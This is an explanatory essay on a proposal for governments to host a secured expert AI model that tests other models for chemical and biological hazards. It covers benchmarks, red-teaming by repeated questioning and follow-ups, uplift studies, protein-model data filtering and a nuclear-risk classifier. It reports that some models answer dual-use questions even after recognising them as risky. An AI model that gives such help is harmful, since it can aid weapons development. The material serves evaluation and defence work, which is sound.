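# Should a government host a secured expert AI model to test other AI models for chemical and biological hazards?

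## What the proposal is and the argument for it

Companies that build advanced AI models test them, usually before release, for knowledge and skills that could help someone cause harm with chemicals or biological agents. Some governments now do this too. One proposal for improving these tests is for a national government to use its own AI model to test other models. The government would train this model, or host one that somebody else had trained, and give it expert knowledge of chemistry and biology. That could include *restricted knowledge*, meaning classified or otherwise withheld information about chemical and biological threats. The government would keep the model private and under strict security.

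The government's model is the *expert evaluator model*, and the model under test is the *candidate model*. Testers look for *hazardous features*, which are capabilities or behaviours of the candidate model that could materially help someone cause chemical or biological harm. A trained model consists of a very large set of learned numbers, its *weights*. The expert evaluator model needs security because anyone who copies its weights has the model.

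### Language models and biological AI models

Candidate models come in two kinds. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, reads and writes text. Pannu (2025), in testimony to the US House of Representatives, judged that language models already surpass any individual in breadth of biology knowledge. A *biological AI model* learns from sequences, structures or other biological data and usually outputs a design or a prediction rather than prose.

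The difference matters for testing, and much of the published thinking about it responds to *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), a request for information from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations*, Curtis, Johnson and colleagues (2024), writing as members of a consortium of protein-design researchers, gave examples from their own field. AlphaFold2 takes a protein's amino-acid sequence and predicts its three-dimensional shape. ProteinMPNN takes a shape and proposes sequences that could fold into it. A tester can ask a language model a question and see whether it answers well or declines, but these tools don't take questions. An amino-acid sequence doesn't show what the user wants it for, and a structure predictor that withheld some structures would be failing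 at its core task.

Batalis and Venkatram (2024), policy researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also argued in *RFI Response* that testing only for harmful outputs can't separate danger from general competence. Their example is a model that makes proteins more stable. The physics of stability is the same for a medicine and a toxin, so a model that can improve one can improve the other.

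Some testing is still possible. The developers of ESM3, a model that generates proteins, compared a version trained without potentially concerning viral sequences with one trained with them, scoring both against existing laboratory measurements. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024), leaving the data out weakened the model on viral proteins without unduly harming it elsewhere. That test didn't require an expert to judge answers, so having one model examine another fits language models best, although the boundary between language models and biological tools is blurring. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' joint safety body, warned in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that a language-model agent working with biological tools may have capabilities that testers miss when they examine either one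 alone.

### How a test works today

Batalis and Venkatram divide the design of a safety test into deciding what to measure, deciding how to measure it, and interpreting the result. On what to measure, they separate two questions that people often confuse: whether a model can produce some output, and whether that output is useful to a malicious person, who could also consult the internet or a library.

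Evaluators usually measure capability with a benchmark, or *static question set*, which is a fixed list of questions with reference answers or marking rules. A *grader*, which may be a person or another model, scores the answers. WMDP is a public benchmark that uses multiple-choice questions as a proxy for weapons-related knowledge. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 79.4% on WMDP's chemistry questions, compared with a human expert baseline of 43.3%. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes a harder set, the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory protocols. Its makers intended the questions to be impossible to look up, and expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-areas.

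Developers tend to combine several such sets. In *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta used WMDP, the virology test and its own questions, and found that its model did no better than comparable open models. This result is reassuring only to the extent that those other models are safe. Amazon brought in outside specialists, and *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025) describes a panel of 30 questions on knowledge and reasoning relevant to biological weapons. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risk, assessed one model before its release in 2026, with the developer's biological content filters switched off. The model beat every human expert score on SecureBio's static questions. Its results on longer computational biology tasks were strong but less conclusive.

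High benchmark scores are easy to misread. Batalis and Venkatram compare them to a student's exam results, where an excellent mark doesn't prove that the student can apply the material elsewhere. A benchmark also stops distinguishing between models once they have all improved enough to score near the top, and its questions can end up in the training data.

Testers can also probe a model by hand through *red-teaming*, in which people try to draw out information or behaviour that the model's developer wants to prevent. The biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific did this for Anthropic in 2023, and its executive chair described the work in a written statement to a US Senate forum (Casagrande, 2023). Gryphon's staff wrote several dozen questions about the critical knowledge gaps on the way to a biological weapon. They asked each question at least ten times, since a language model can vary its answer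 to the same question. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time. A team member who had done postdoctoral research on a pandemic-capable virus found that the models could troubleshoot common problems with that virus at a postdoctoral level, which a less specialised tester might not have been able to judge.

Usefulness is harder to establish because it takes an experiment with people. Such experiments measure *uplift*, which is how much better a person does at a task with an AI model than with the other resources available. Casagrande described one that his firm ran with the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Teams with a language model planned the operational side of a hypothetical attack significantly better than teams with only the internet, but the scientific side of their plans was not significantly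 different. He called the results preliminary because few teams took part. Batalis and Venkatram cite a similar RAND study in which differences in the participants' expertise probably mattered more than access to the model. These trials are slow and their results are noisy, which helps explain why developers rely so heavily on question sets.

### Why the tests are hard to share

Tests of this kind can be *information hazards*, meaning true information whose spread could enable harm. A good question identifies an obstacle that holds attackers back, and a correct answer helps someone overcome it. Detailed results show which model can provide that help. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a partnership of public and private researchers, warned in *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024) that results could serve as "a roadmap" for getting past a model's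 safeguards, and that even a precise definition of a dangerous capability might reveal something useful to an attacker. It recommended access controls on detailed methods, test sets and results.

Keeping the test questions secret protects the public and also keeps the scores valid. If developers train on the questions, deliberately or by accident, the score no longer measures the model's ability. SecureBio keeps some of its tasks completely private and regularly compares a model's scores on the private and shared tasks, since a mismatch suggests that the model has already seen the shared questions.

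The drawback is that outsiders can check very little. Casagrande gave the Senate only a high-level summary of what he could share publicly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a standard for what developers should disclose about their chemical and biological tests. In its sample wording, an imaginary developer reports a virology troubleshooting test, concedes that the test does not specifically include pathogens that have been used as weapons, and argues that it is still informative. Tests that developers can safely describe in public are often proxies of this kind for the hazards people worry about. An expert evaluator model is attractive because a government could keep the real questions, the answers and the expertise needed for marking in one secured system, and release only a verdict.

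### Where the proposal comes from

No known published source makes this exact proposal. Someone may have made it in a closed briefing or a talk, which would be hard to trace. Two specialists on AI and biology gave statements to the Senate forum of December 2023, but neither proposed it.

Neither Casagrande's text nor Titus (2023) proposes a government-held model that judges other models, though Casagrande came close to the problem. He wanted larger experiments on uplift, and he described the tests his firm was building as tools that developers would use to keep unsafe models from the public. Titus, a former Defense Department biotechnology official, asked for baselines. He had asked many red-teamers how much of what the models told them was already on the internet, and to his knowledge nobody had made the comparison. He favoured using AI against the risks that AI creates, but his example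 was a rapid response to a new biological threat.

The closest official ideas date from 2024, when the Department of Homeland Security published a report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, as President Biden's executive order on AI required. FedScoop reported in *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* that the department saw a risk in developers' varied approaches and "inconsistent access" to expertise on chemical and biological threats. The department recommended that the federal government create evaluation standards for language models, consisting of questions or lines of questioning and thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses". It also suggested that the government give threat training to people who evaluate and red-team models, provided they pass background checks or obtain security clearances.

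Together, those two recommendations cover much of the proposal. The government would set the questions, draw the line between acceptable and dangerous answers, and share sensitive knowledge with the people who apply it. But that knowledge would stay with people rather than being built into an AI model, and FedScoop found it unclear what the evaluation standards would involve in practice. Defense One also noted in *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) that the recommendations were not binding.

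In *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat*, Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office behind the report, told Nover why it focused on chemical and biological threats. She said that AI-assisted innovation was further along in chemistry and biology than in the nuclear field, and that some AI models had already absorbed chemical and biological formulas. The Department of Energy was writing a separate, classified report on radiological and nuclear threats.

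In October 2024, NIST's request followed from the US AI Safety Institute, the part of NIST that tests AI models, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institute asked what methods exist or could exist for assessing the dual-use risks of chemical and biological models, whether one method could work for different types of model, and what makes better tests hard to develop. It also asked about models that work together and what national AI safety institutes could contribute. These questions were broad enough for a response to suggest an expert evaluator model.

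Some of the replies contain parts of the proposal. The Johns Hopkins center wanted the government or a third party to offer a standard suite of evaluations for dangerous capabilities in biological AI models, so that developers would not each have to create their own. EBRC's members thought developers could build safety models to spot harmful training data or outputs, but expected a general-purpose version to be difficult because the inputs vary so much. In comments to NIST on a separate request, SecureBio had recommended *model-graded* evaluations, in which one model grades another's answers, alongside static questions and practical tasks. The think tank CSIS, in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, has since urged CAISI to lead the testing of biological design tools. A hackathon paper, *Biorisk-gym*, uses AI to run a biological risk evaluation and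 plans for secure, tiered access because the outputs would be so sensitive. No one appears to have published a call to combine these parts under government ownership.

### What the proposal is not

The expert evaluator model would examine other AI models, using specialist knowledge that commercial models lack. It is easy to confuse with the commercial AI models that governments already run on sensitive systems. For example, the Associated Press, in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, reported on an exercise in which US intelligence agencies worked with Anthropic and used its Mythos model to look for weaknesses in government computers.

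An Energy Department plan for scientific models that draw on classified data is closer to this proposal, because the government would hold the models itself, although it would use them for research. In its comments on the plan, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) warned that training on the most sensitive biological data could give a model hazardous capabilities of its own, and that misuse of the model could pose risks on the scale of an epidemic or a pandemic.

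A government could instead keep a secret list of test questions, which would deal with much of the information hazard and be far cheaper. Officials can also already use restricted knowledge to test models without building a special one. Axios reported in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) that US nuclear specialists began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, in what Anthropic believed was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. But with a fixed list, somebody still has to mark the answers, including ones that nobody foresaw when writing the marking rules, and the list can't follow up on a partly revealing reply. An expert evaluator model is supposed to do both, at a volume that a handful of cleared specialists could not manage.

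### The argument in six premises

This section builds the case for the proposal from the problem it is meant to solve, because no advocate's text was available. The case depends on six premises and fails if any of them is false. For example, if the expert model were no better at testing other models than cleared specialists with a secret question list, the government should spend its money on the specialists.

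1. Testers can recognise some hazards only with restricted or rare expert knowledge. The two adjectives lead to different places. Casagrande's virologist had rare knowledge, which a company can hire. Only restricted knowledge gives a government something that others cannot buy.

2. A model applies that knowledge better than the alternatives do. Besides specialists and secret questions, these include a *classifier*, a model that sorts text into categories such as harmful and harmless without answering it.

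3. The model's verdicts are reliable. It would have to catch dangerous answers without condemning ordinary biology, and it might face candidate models that know more than it does. SecureBio's 2026 result, with a candidate above every human expert score, makes this more than a theoretical worry.

4. A government can build the model and keep it current. When Casagrande's team put its questions to versions of the models that simulated those of several months or a year earlier, the older versions did significantly worse. An evaluator that stood still for a year could fall behind by as much.

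5. The government can secure the model well enough that it removes more risk than it adds. The knowledge that lets it recognise dangerous help would probably let it give such help too.

6. A government is a legitimate and accountable holder. Developers and scientists would have to accept verdicts whose grounds they might never see, and some of them are wary already. In a survey of protein-design researchers that Curtis and colleagues ran, most respondents did not find credible the safety and security reasons that others had given for limiting access to tools in their field.

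## What the expert model would do in a test

The tests that developers already run suggest four jobs for an expert evaluator model. A government could give the model all four or only one. The choice determines whether the model needs dangerous knowledge, because some of the jobs can be done with a good marking scheme instead.

| Job | What the model receives | What it does | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
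| Examiner | A description of the skill to test and the kind of user to imitate | Writes a problem, puts it to the candidate model and follows up on the answers | A transcript of the conversation |
| Grader | A transcript and a marking scheme | Scores the answers for accuracy and for usefulness to an attacker | Scores, with reasons |
| Reference | The problems that the candidate received | Solves them itself | Its own answers, for a grader to score alongside the candidate's |
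| Output screener | A molecule or sequence that the candidate designed | Compares the design with known hazards, or predicts what it would do | A judgement of how hazardous the design is |

### A worked test with yeast

Suppose testers want to know whether a candidate model can help a beginner work out why an experiment failed. A harmless version of the task uses baker's yeast. A student prepares a flask of growth medium, adds yeast from a frozen stock and leaves the flask in a warm shaker overnight. In the morning the liquid is still clear, so the yeast hasn't grown. She had added the yeast just after taking the medium out of the steriliser, and the heat killed it.

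A static question set would turn this into a multiple-choice item. The candidate reads the student's notes, sees four explanations and picks one. ProtocolQA, one of the public tests in Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, works much like this. Its questions present published laboratory protocols with steps changed or omitted, and the model has to identify the step that needs correcting. These items are easy to mark, and everyone who marks them gets the same result. But a model that can't diagnose the problem will still guess correctly a quarter of the time, and a model that saw the question during training may reproduce the answer. SecureBio watches for leaks by adding canary strings to its tests, distinctive text that testers can search for later.

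An examiner would start from the skill being tested and invent a case. It makes up the student, her notes and the hidden cause, and it leaves the hot medium out of the opening message. The candidate might reply that the frozen stock was dead, that the medium lacked sugar or that something was too hot. Answering as the student, the examiner then says that she spread some of the same stock on a fresh plate and it grew. A good adviser would rule out dead stock and ask about temperature, whereas a model that was only reciting common causes would probably repeat them. The examiner can also rerun the case with a different hidden cause, such as forgotten sugar, to see whether the diagnosis changes with the evidence, which a fixed question can't show.

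Existing software already does parts of this job. *Biorisk-gym* describes an Anthropic pipeline from December 2025 that generates scenarios, holds multi-turn conversations and has a model score the transcripts. Researchers at Argonne, a US national laboratory, are building a prototype in which several AI agents together generate a benchmark, according to the lab's *Making LLMs safer for scientific applications*. The researchers leave open whether adversarial agents trained in one scientific field would adapt to others, which would matter for an evaluator that has to cover both chemistry and biology. Candidate models that receive different conversations have also not taken the same test, so testers would need many cases for each skill, or a common set of opening questions, before they could compare the scores.

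The grader scores the transcript. For the yeast case, the marking scheme could give one point for identifying heat as the cause, one for suggesting a check that distinguishes heat from other causes, one for a fix that works, and one for avoiding advice that would spoil the next attempt. One candidate might reply that conditions were probably unsuitable for growth, which is true but doesn't help the student fix the problem. Another might tell her to let the medium cool before she adds the yeast, and to run a second flask for comparison. A grader that scored only accuracy would pass both answers. To score usefulness, it has to judge whether the student would have a growing culture the next day. In a real test, the imagined user is an attacker, and a useful answer gets the attacker past an obstacle.

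Meta's results suggest that the form of a question can greatly affect a model's score. In BioLP-Bench, another test in its report, a model has to find the mistake that would make a protocol fail and ignore harmless changes. It answers in its own words, and another model grades the answer. Meta's model scored 17.7% on this test, compared with 43.6% on Meta's own multiple-choice questions about protocols. The two tests cover different material, so the format can't explain the whole gap, but a model is far less likely to guess an open-ended answer correctly.

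The other reason to have a model do the grading is the number of answers. In a 2024 study by OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific, summarised in *Biorisk-gym*, human experts scored what the participants produced. That is feasible for a trial with a limited number of people. *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande* (2023) describes a comparison of older and newer models in which Casagrande's team used more than a dozen questions and asked them 10,000 times. Scoring those answers by hand would be much harder. A model can mark that many, although it will get some wrong.

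Suppose the candidate earns 70% of the marks on a hundred yeast cases. This score is hard to interpret alone, because the cases may be easy. In the reference job, the expert evaluator model works through the same cases with the same tools and number of attempts, and a grader marks its answers without being told which model wrote them. If the expert model earns 72%, the candidate is about as good at this task as a specialist system, but if it earns 95%, the candidate is much worse. Cases that both models fail are worth rechecking, since the student's notes may contain too little information for anyone to find the cause.

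Testers already compare candidate models with people and with ordinary models, and the conclusion depends heavily on which comparison they choose. On a SecureBio test of practical troubleshooting in molecular biology, Meta reports that its own model scored 32.7%, about the same as human experts, who scored 33.0%. That was well below the 47.4% scored by the best of the three openly available models that Meta used for comparison.

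Human experts are also becoming a less useful standard. Pannu told Congress in December 2025 that some language models now outperform expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Signature Science, a contractor, advertises an alternative on its sales page *National Security*, which offers chemistry and biology questions for comparing a model with human experts or with "other reference models". A specialist model could set a standard above human performance, but only while it outperforms the models being tested. Once one of them overtakes it, the comparison shows only that the tested model is better, not how dangerous its extra ability is.

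### Which jobs need hazardous knowledge

The yeast test involves no secrets. If a dangerous pathogen replaced the yeast, the reference model would need the most hazardous knowledge, because it has to solve the problem itself. It must also answer every question, because refusals make a model look less capable than it is. One of the models in Meta's comparison refused 3–4% of the company's private questions about stand-ins for dangerous agents. A government would therefore want a reference model without the usual safeguards against harmful answers, which would make it the most dangerous version of the expert evaluator model to build or lose.

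An examiner model can do its work with less expertise. Human specialists who know which obstacles hold attackers back can include that knowledge in the examiner's instructions, and they can disguise it. For one of its tests, Meta worked with outside experts who chose 15 low-risk organisms with properties similar to those of high-risk agents. The experts wrote protocols for handling these stand-ins and added variants for different methods and conditions, producing 60 protocols and 400 questions. Choosing the stand-ins took expertise about the real agents, but a model that asks the questions doesn't need it. However, such an examiner would miss a reply that matters only for the real agent, because it wouldn't recognise that there was something to follow up.

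How much the grader needs to know depends on how well specialists can predict the answers. If they predict the good ones, the marking scheme contains the hazardous knowledge and the grader only has to match each answer to it. This has a security advantage, because officials can lock away or delete a marking scheme after each test but can't easily remove knowledge from a model's weights. But if the model being tested suggests an approach that the scheme doesn't mention, judging whether it would work takes roughly the same knowledge as solving the problem. This is more likely to affect scores for usefulness than scores for accuracy, because much of biology is in textbooks, while the practical obstacles that have stopped real attackers may not be.

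The simplest output screener measures how similar each design is to the known hazardous molecules and sequences on a list. It doesn't have to be a language model. But such lists go out of date. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues argue in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that safety tests should look at what a model can do rather than at particular pathogens, partly because biotechnology increasingly uses parts of organisms to confer new traits. They add that a list can create a false sense of security.

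A more capable screener would predict the properties of a design that resembles nothing on the list. The model would have to contain the knowledge needed to do this, and that knowledge could be misused. A model that can identify the most toxic of a thousand molecules in order to block it can also identify it for someone who wants it. The screener's result would still be a prediction that only laboratory work could confirm.

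### Why biological AI models need a different test

The yeast conversation requires a candidate model that reads questions and writes replies, which biological AI models generally don't do. CSET noted that even specialised question sets, such as WMDP and GPQA (a set of very difficult science questions), are for evaluating chatbots.

No single replacement exists, because the models differ so much. Some work with images, and others with genetic sequences, protein sequences or protein structures. A test that scores predicted structures is useless for a model that only produces DNA sequences. Pannu and colleagues found no common approach in the AI industry to evaluating the risks of biological models. They also knew of no published third-party biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures.

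When there is no conversation to grade, testers need tasks whose right answers they already know from the laboratory. The best-developed of these tasks is predicting how mutations affect a protein. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and these mutations swap one amino acid for another. In deep mutational scanning, researchers make many variants of a protein and measure how well each one works. ProteinGym collects results from 217 such experiments. *One protein is all you need* (2024) describes ProteinGym as the standard benchmark for predicting protein fitness, meaning how well a variant performs in the experiment.

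Protein language models learn by filling in hidden amino acids in known sequences, and testers can use this to score a mutation. They hide the position where the mutation occurs and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the new and the original amino acid:

score = log p(new) − log p(original)

A strongly negative score means the change looks unusual given the proteins in the training data, and such changes often do damage. The model hasn't trained on the laboratory measurements, so researchers call the test *zero-shot*. *Forecasting viral antigenic evolution from phylogenetic trees* cautions that the score doesn't estimate the probability that a mutation will later turn up in circulating viruses.

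Testers then rank the variants twice, by the model's scores and by the measurements, and calculate how well the two rankings agree. The usual measure is the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. When there are no ties among *n* variants, and *d* is the difference between a variant's two ranks, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

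If a model ranks five variants correctly except for swapping two neighbours, the correlation is 0.9.

### The ESM3 comparison

ProteinGym began as a measure of performance, and EvolutionaryScale turned it into a safety test for ESM3, its model of protein sequence, structure and function, which was published in *Science*. The company trained one version of ESM3 with the concerning viral sequences and one without, then compared how well each predicted the effects of mutations, using laboratory measurements from ProteinGym. Filtering out the sequences weakened the predictions mainly for viral proteins.

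The non-viral proteins serve as a control. If the filtered version had become worse at everything, the viral result might only mean that it was a poorer model. Since the loss was largely confined to viral proteins, the missing data is the likely explanation. This makes the comparison a good test of whether filtering works, which is one of the uses the Johns Hopkins center recommends for it. The comparison can't show that the filtered version is safe or that the unfiltered one is dangerous, because no score marks where a model becomes a threat.

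In a larger study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, trained filtered and unfiltered versions of an older protein model, ESM-2, at five sizes. They tested the models on 31 viral and 186 non-viral datasets from ProteinGym. In the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the average correlation on the viral datasets by 0.124. In the three smallest models, the effect on this task wasn't statistically significant, so a trial on a small model could have suggested that the filter did nothing.

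The loss also varied widely between virus families. In the largest model, the correlation fell by 0.342 across six datasets from the retrovirus family but by only 0.018 across nine datasets from the family that includes influenza viruses. The overall figure is therefore of very little use for judging the effect on influenza. Maiwald and colleagues trained each version only once and studied a single type of model, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other models. They also found that further training could restore the lost performance, so a test result applies only to the version tested.

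The answers to biological benchmarks, like those to ordinary question sets, can leak into a model's training data. *ViroGym* (2026), a benchmark for viral proteins, excludes ESM3 from its zero-shot ranking of pandemic predictions for this reason. ESM3's training data includes viral sequences from after 2021, and most of the benchmark's data comes from after 2020.

A government that wanted to repeat the ESM3 comparison would also need the developer's help, because a finished model doesn't come with a second version trained on different data. Training one can be expensive, and an outsider may not have the original data. Without the second version, officials could still run the finished model on the viral datasets and compare it with other models. That would show how capable the model is, but not how much of its capability came from sensitive data.

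### One model or several tools

For language models, a single expert evaluator model could act as examiner, grader and reference, since all three jobs consist of reading and writing text. The government would only have to change the model's instructions for each job. But one job would no longer provide an independent check on another. If the evaluator was wrong about how much heat yeast can survive, it could write a test case based on that mistake, mark a correct diagnosis as wrong and then give full marks to the answer it wrote as the reference. Using different models for different jobs, or having people write the marking scheme, would reduce that risk.

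The same evaluator couldn't test biological models. In the ESM3 comparison, laboratory measurements took the place of the grader, and the reference was a second protein model. Screeners for molecules and for protein sequences would probably also have to be separate systems, because they work with different data. A language model could operate all of these tools, choose suitable datasets for each candidate and explain the results to officials, but the scores wouldn't come from its own knowledge of biology.

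Expert knowledge would still help decide which tests to run. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comment on US AISI RFI* (2024) recommended starting from a clearly defined threat, finding the technical bottlenecks an attacker faces, and then testing whether a biological model removes them. It also noted that the bottlenecks may differ when several models work together. To test a language model that uses a protein design tool, an examiner could set the task, a screener could assess the designs, and a grader could mark the accompanying plan.

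If the proposal is meant to cover both kinds of candidate, it amounts to a collection of tools, one of which is the expert language model. Such a collection is closer to the standard suite of tests that the Johns Hopkins center asked for, though the center acknowledged that automating tests across such varied capabilities and designs remains a challenge. According to Maiwald and colleagues, no benchmark yet connects a protein model's scores to biological risk. This is the largest gap, and a better evaluator wouldn't close it, because a language model trained on expert text can't supply the laboratory evidence that such a benchmark would need.

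## Whether the same knowledge could be used without such a model

A government that knows more than AI developers about chemical and biological threats can build that knowledge into a model or use it in other ways, such as through specialists, secret questions or a classifier. The first two premises of the argument are that testers need restricted or rare knowledge to recognise some hazards, and that a model would apply this knowledge better than those alternatives.

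### What a government may know that developers don't

Staff without security clearances can't lawfully receive classified information, which could include what past attackers tried and where they got stuck. A developer's biologists can judge whether a model's answer is correct, but they would have no reason to give that answer special attention if it solved a problem that had defeated a real group known only to an intelligence agency.

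Anthropic gave a similar reason for working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency responsible for nuclear weapons. It said information about those weapons is so sensitive that a private company has trouble assessing the risk alone. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts information about nuclear weapon design even when nobody in government produced it, but no comparable US law covers pathogens or toxic chemicals. Much of what scientists know about them is in journals and textbooks.

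A model may be able to work out a well-kept secret from public information, even if the secret was never in its training data. President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) noted that AI systems had already drawn "previously inaccessible insight" from redacted and anonymised data. If a candidate model rediscovered a secret method, a tester who didn't know the secret would see one more plausible suggestion, and might even mark it wrong because no textbook mentions it. This is the best argument for premise 1, because hiring more biologists wouldn't solve the problem.

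Restricted knowledge could also help testers decide which hazards matter most. A recent chemistry test suggests that this is a separate skill from knowing the chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions that the company Scale AI developed with CAISI and published in October 2026. The questions are realistic, have both harmless and harmful uses, and cover areas such as molecular design and synthesis. Scale tested about 30 advanced models on them. The models' assessments of how serious a question was often differed from the experts', and models that identified a question as dual-use still answered it in most cases. Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, had expected the models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

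A model can know a lot of chemistry and still judge danger poorly. This supports using experts, but it doesn't show that they need secret information. Scale's reviewers were chemists with PhD-level training, and neither FedScoop nor Scale attributes their ratings to classified information. According to *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026), CAISI and other US government specialists contributed earlier, by informing the test's scope and question types.

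Developers also catch some hazards with the knowledge they already have. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that Anthropic said in September 2026 it had shut down several potential attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. This doesn't show how many dangerous requests the company missed, and no public count would include missed requests that only an intelligence agency would have recognised.

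### What the test scores show

The main objection to premise 1 is that much hazardous knowledge is already public and that commercial models have learned it. On several tests, these models match or beat human experts.

| Test | When reported | Models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, chemistry questions | 2025 | 79.4% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 43.3% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | December 2025 | Some models above expert virologists | 22.1% |
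| SecureBio's molecular biology troubleshooting test | 2026 | 32.7% (Meta's model), 47.4% (best open model in the comparison) | 33.0% |
| DualChem | October 2026 | About 50% typically, about 67% for the best | No figure in FedScoop's report |

Guessing doesn't explain the WMDP result. Each WMDP question has four options, so someone who knows nothing will average 25%. If a test-taker either knows the answer or guesses blindly, the share of questions they know, *k*, follows from their score, *s*:

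k = (s − 0.25) / 0.75

This formula puts the share of questions answered from knowledge at about 73% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 24% for the experts. The correction widens the gap. Breadth probably explains part of the gap, since a chemist knows one or two areas well and a language model is trained on text about all of them.

A multiple-choice score doesn't measure most of what an attacker would need. Someone working alone has to realise which question to ask and then think of the answer. Practical work also has many steps, so a score of 80% on separate questions doesn't mean an 80% chance of success. If a model gives correct advice on each step 80% of the time, and nobody notices the errors, the chance that all ten steps of a procedure are right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Real errors aren't independent and people notice some of them, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

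An experiment that Active Site ran in 2025 provides some direct evidence of this gap. Novices did laboratory work, some with help from language models, and SecureBio and RAND later analysed their conversations with the models. According to the summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Many biosecurity specialists had thought that novices mainly lacked *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people learn by doing and rarely write down. The transcripts suggest that the models' mistakes were also a barrier. Those models are now more than a year old, so the result is more useful for interpreting test scores than for judging what the newest models can do.

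The scores therefore weaken premise 1 without refuting it. They show that a tester can find out without any secrets that a model has a lot of dangerous-sounding scientific knowledge. But a high score on a public test can't show whether the model also has the knowledge that was too sensitive to include. Premise 1 seems to hold for rediscovered secrets and for threats that only an intelligence agency knows about. Testing for ordinary laboratory competence, as most existing tests do, takes rare expertise but no secrets, and a company can hire the experts. It is unknown how many hazards belong in the restricted group, and the people best placed to estimate the number have clearances and can't publish their answer.

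### Specialists, secret questions and shared tests

Even if premise 1 were true for a large number of hazards, a government could leave the knowledge with the people who already have it. Cleared specialists can question a candidate model directly, follow up on a partial answer and recognise a good idea that nobody predicted. The developer learns only what the specialists choose to report. But specialists are slow. NNSA's staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment before the work on safeguards began, and a developer may release several new models in a year.

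A secret question set is quicker to use because the specialists do their work in advance, but it takes time to write. Scale and CAISI signed their research agreement in February 2025 and published DualChem 20 months later, although they may not have spent all of that time on it. DualChem is still useful for telling models apart, since the best of them gets a third of the questions wrong. Scale has kept the questions private so that models can't learn them in training. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company could easily repeat the exercise in any field the government cares about. This is partly a sales pitch, since Scale sells testing services, but repeating the exercise could be easy even though the first attempt took 20 months.

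If a candidate model runs on its developer's computers, the developer can record every question the testers send, whether it comes from a secret list or an expert evaluator model. The developer can infer from a question about an obscure obstacle that somebody in government thinks the obstacle matters. Ten follow-up questions from an evaluator model would reveal more than a single question from a fixed list. To keep the questions secret, the government has to run the candidate on its own secure computers. For nuclear tests, the 2024 memorandum told NNSA to set up the technical and legal means to move companies' models into its facilities quickly and securely.

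The least secretive option is a standard test suite for every developer, which the Johns Hopkins center asked for. The government would write the tests once, and companies could run them as often as they like, including during training, when a problem is easiest to fix. Small companies that can't afford their own biologists would benefit most. But the questions would reach so many people that they couldn't contain anything restricted, and developers could train on them. A shared suite can therefore set a minimum standard for ordinary hazards, but it can't test for restricted information that a model has rediscovered.

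### The nuclear classifier

The closest working example of an AI safety tool that uses restricted knowledge is a classifier that Anthropic built with NNSA and the Department of Energy's national laboratories. It sorts conversations with Claude into those that suggest nuclear weapons development and those that don't. NNSA couldn't share classified information with Anthropic, and Anthropic couldn't share its users' conversations with NNSA.

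NNSA staff tested Claude in a secure environment and learned what worrying conversations with it looked like. They used what they learned to write a list of risk indicators, signs that separate possible weapons work from harmless talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic, much as a central bank tells shopkeepers which marks to check on a banknote without telling them how to print one. Anthropic then turned the list into a real-time classifier.

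To check the classifier, Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA and generated hundreds of artificial test prompts, some concerning and some harmless. It ran the classifier on them and sent the results to NNSA, whose staff checked that the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic made changes based on their comments, and the two repeated the process. Anthropic sent no real user conversations to the government, and the government did not share the secrets behind the indicators.

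In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall it labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. These figures reveal something about the test itself. All the errors were missed concerning prompts, so if *p* is the share of prompts that were concerning:

0.052 × p = 0.038, which gives p ≈ 0.73

Nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were therefore concerning, whereas Anthropic says that nuclear conversations of any kind are rare among real users. The finding of zero false positives also comes from few harmless prompts. If the set had 300 prompts, about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags nearly 4% of harmless conversations would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

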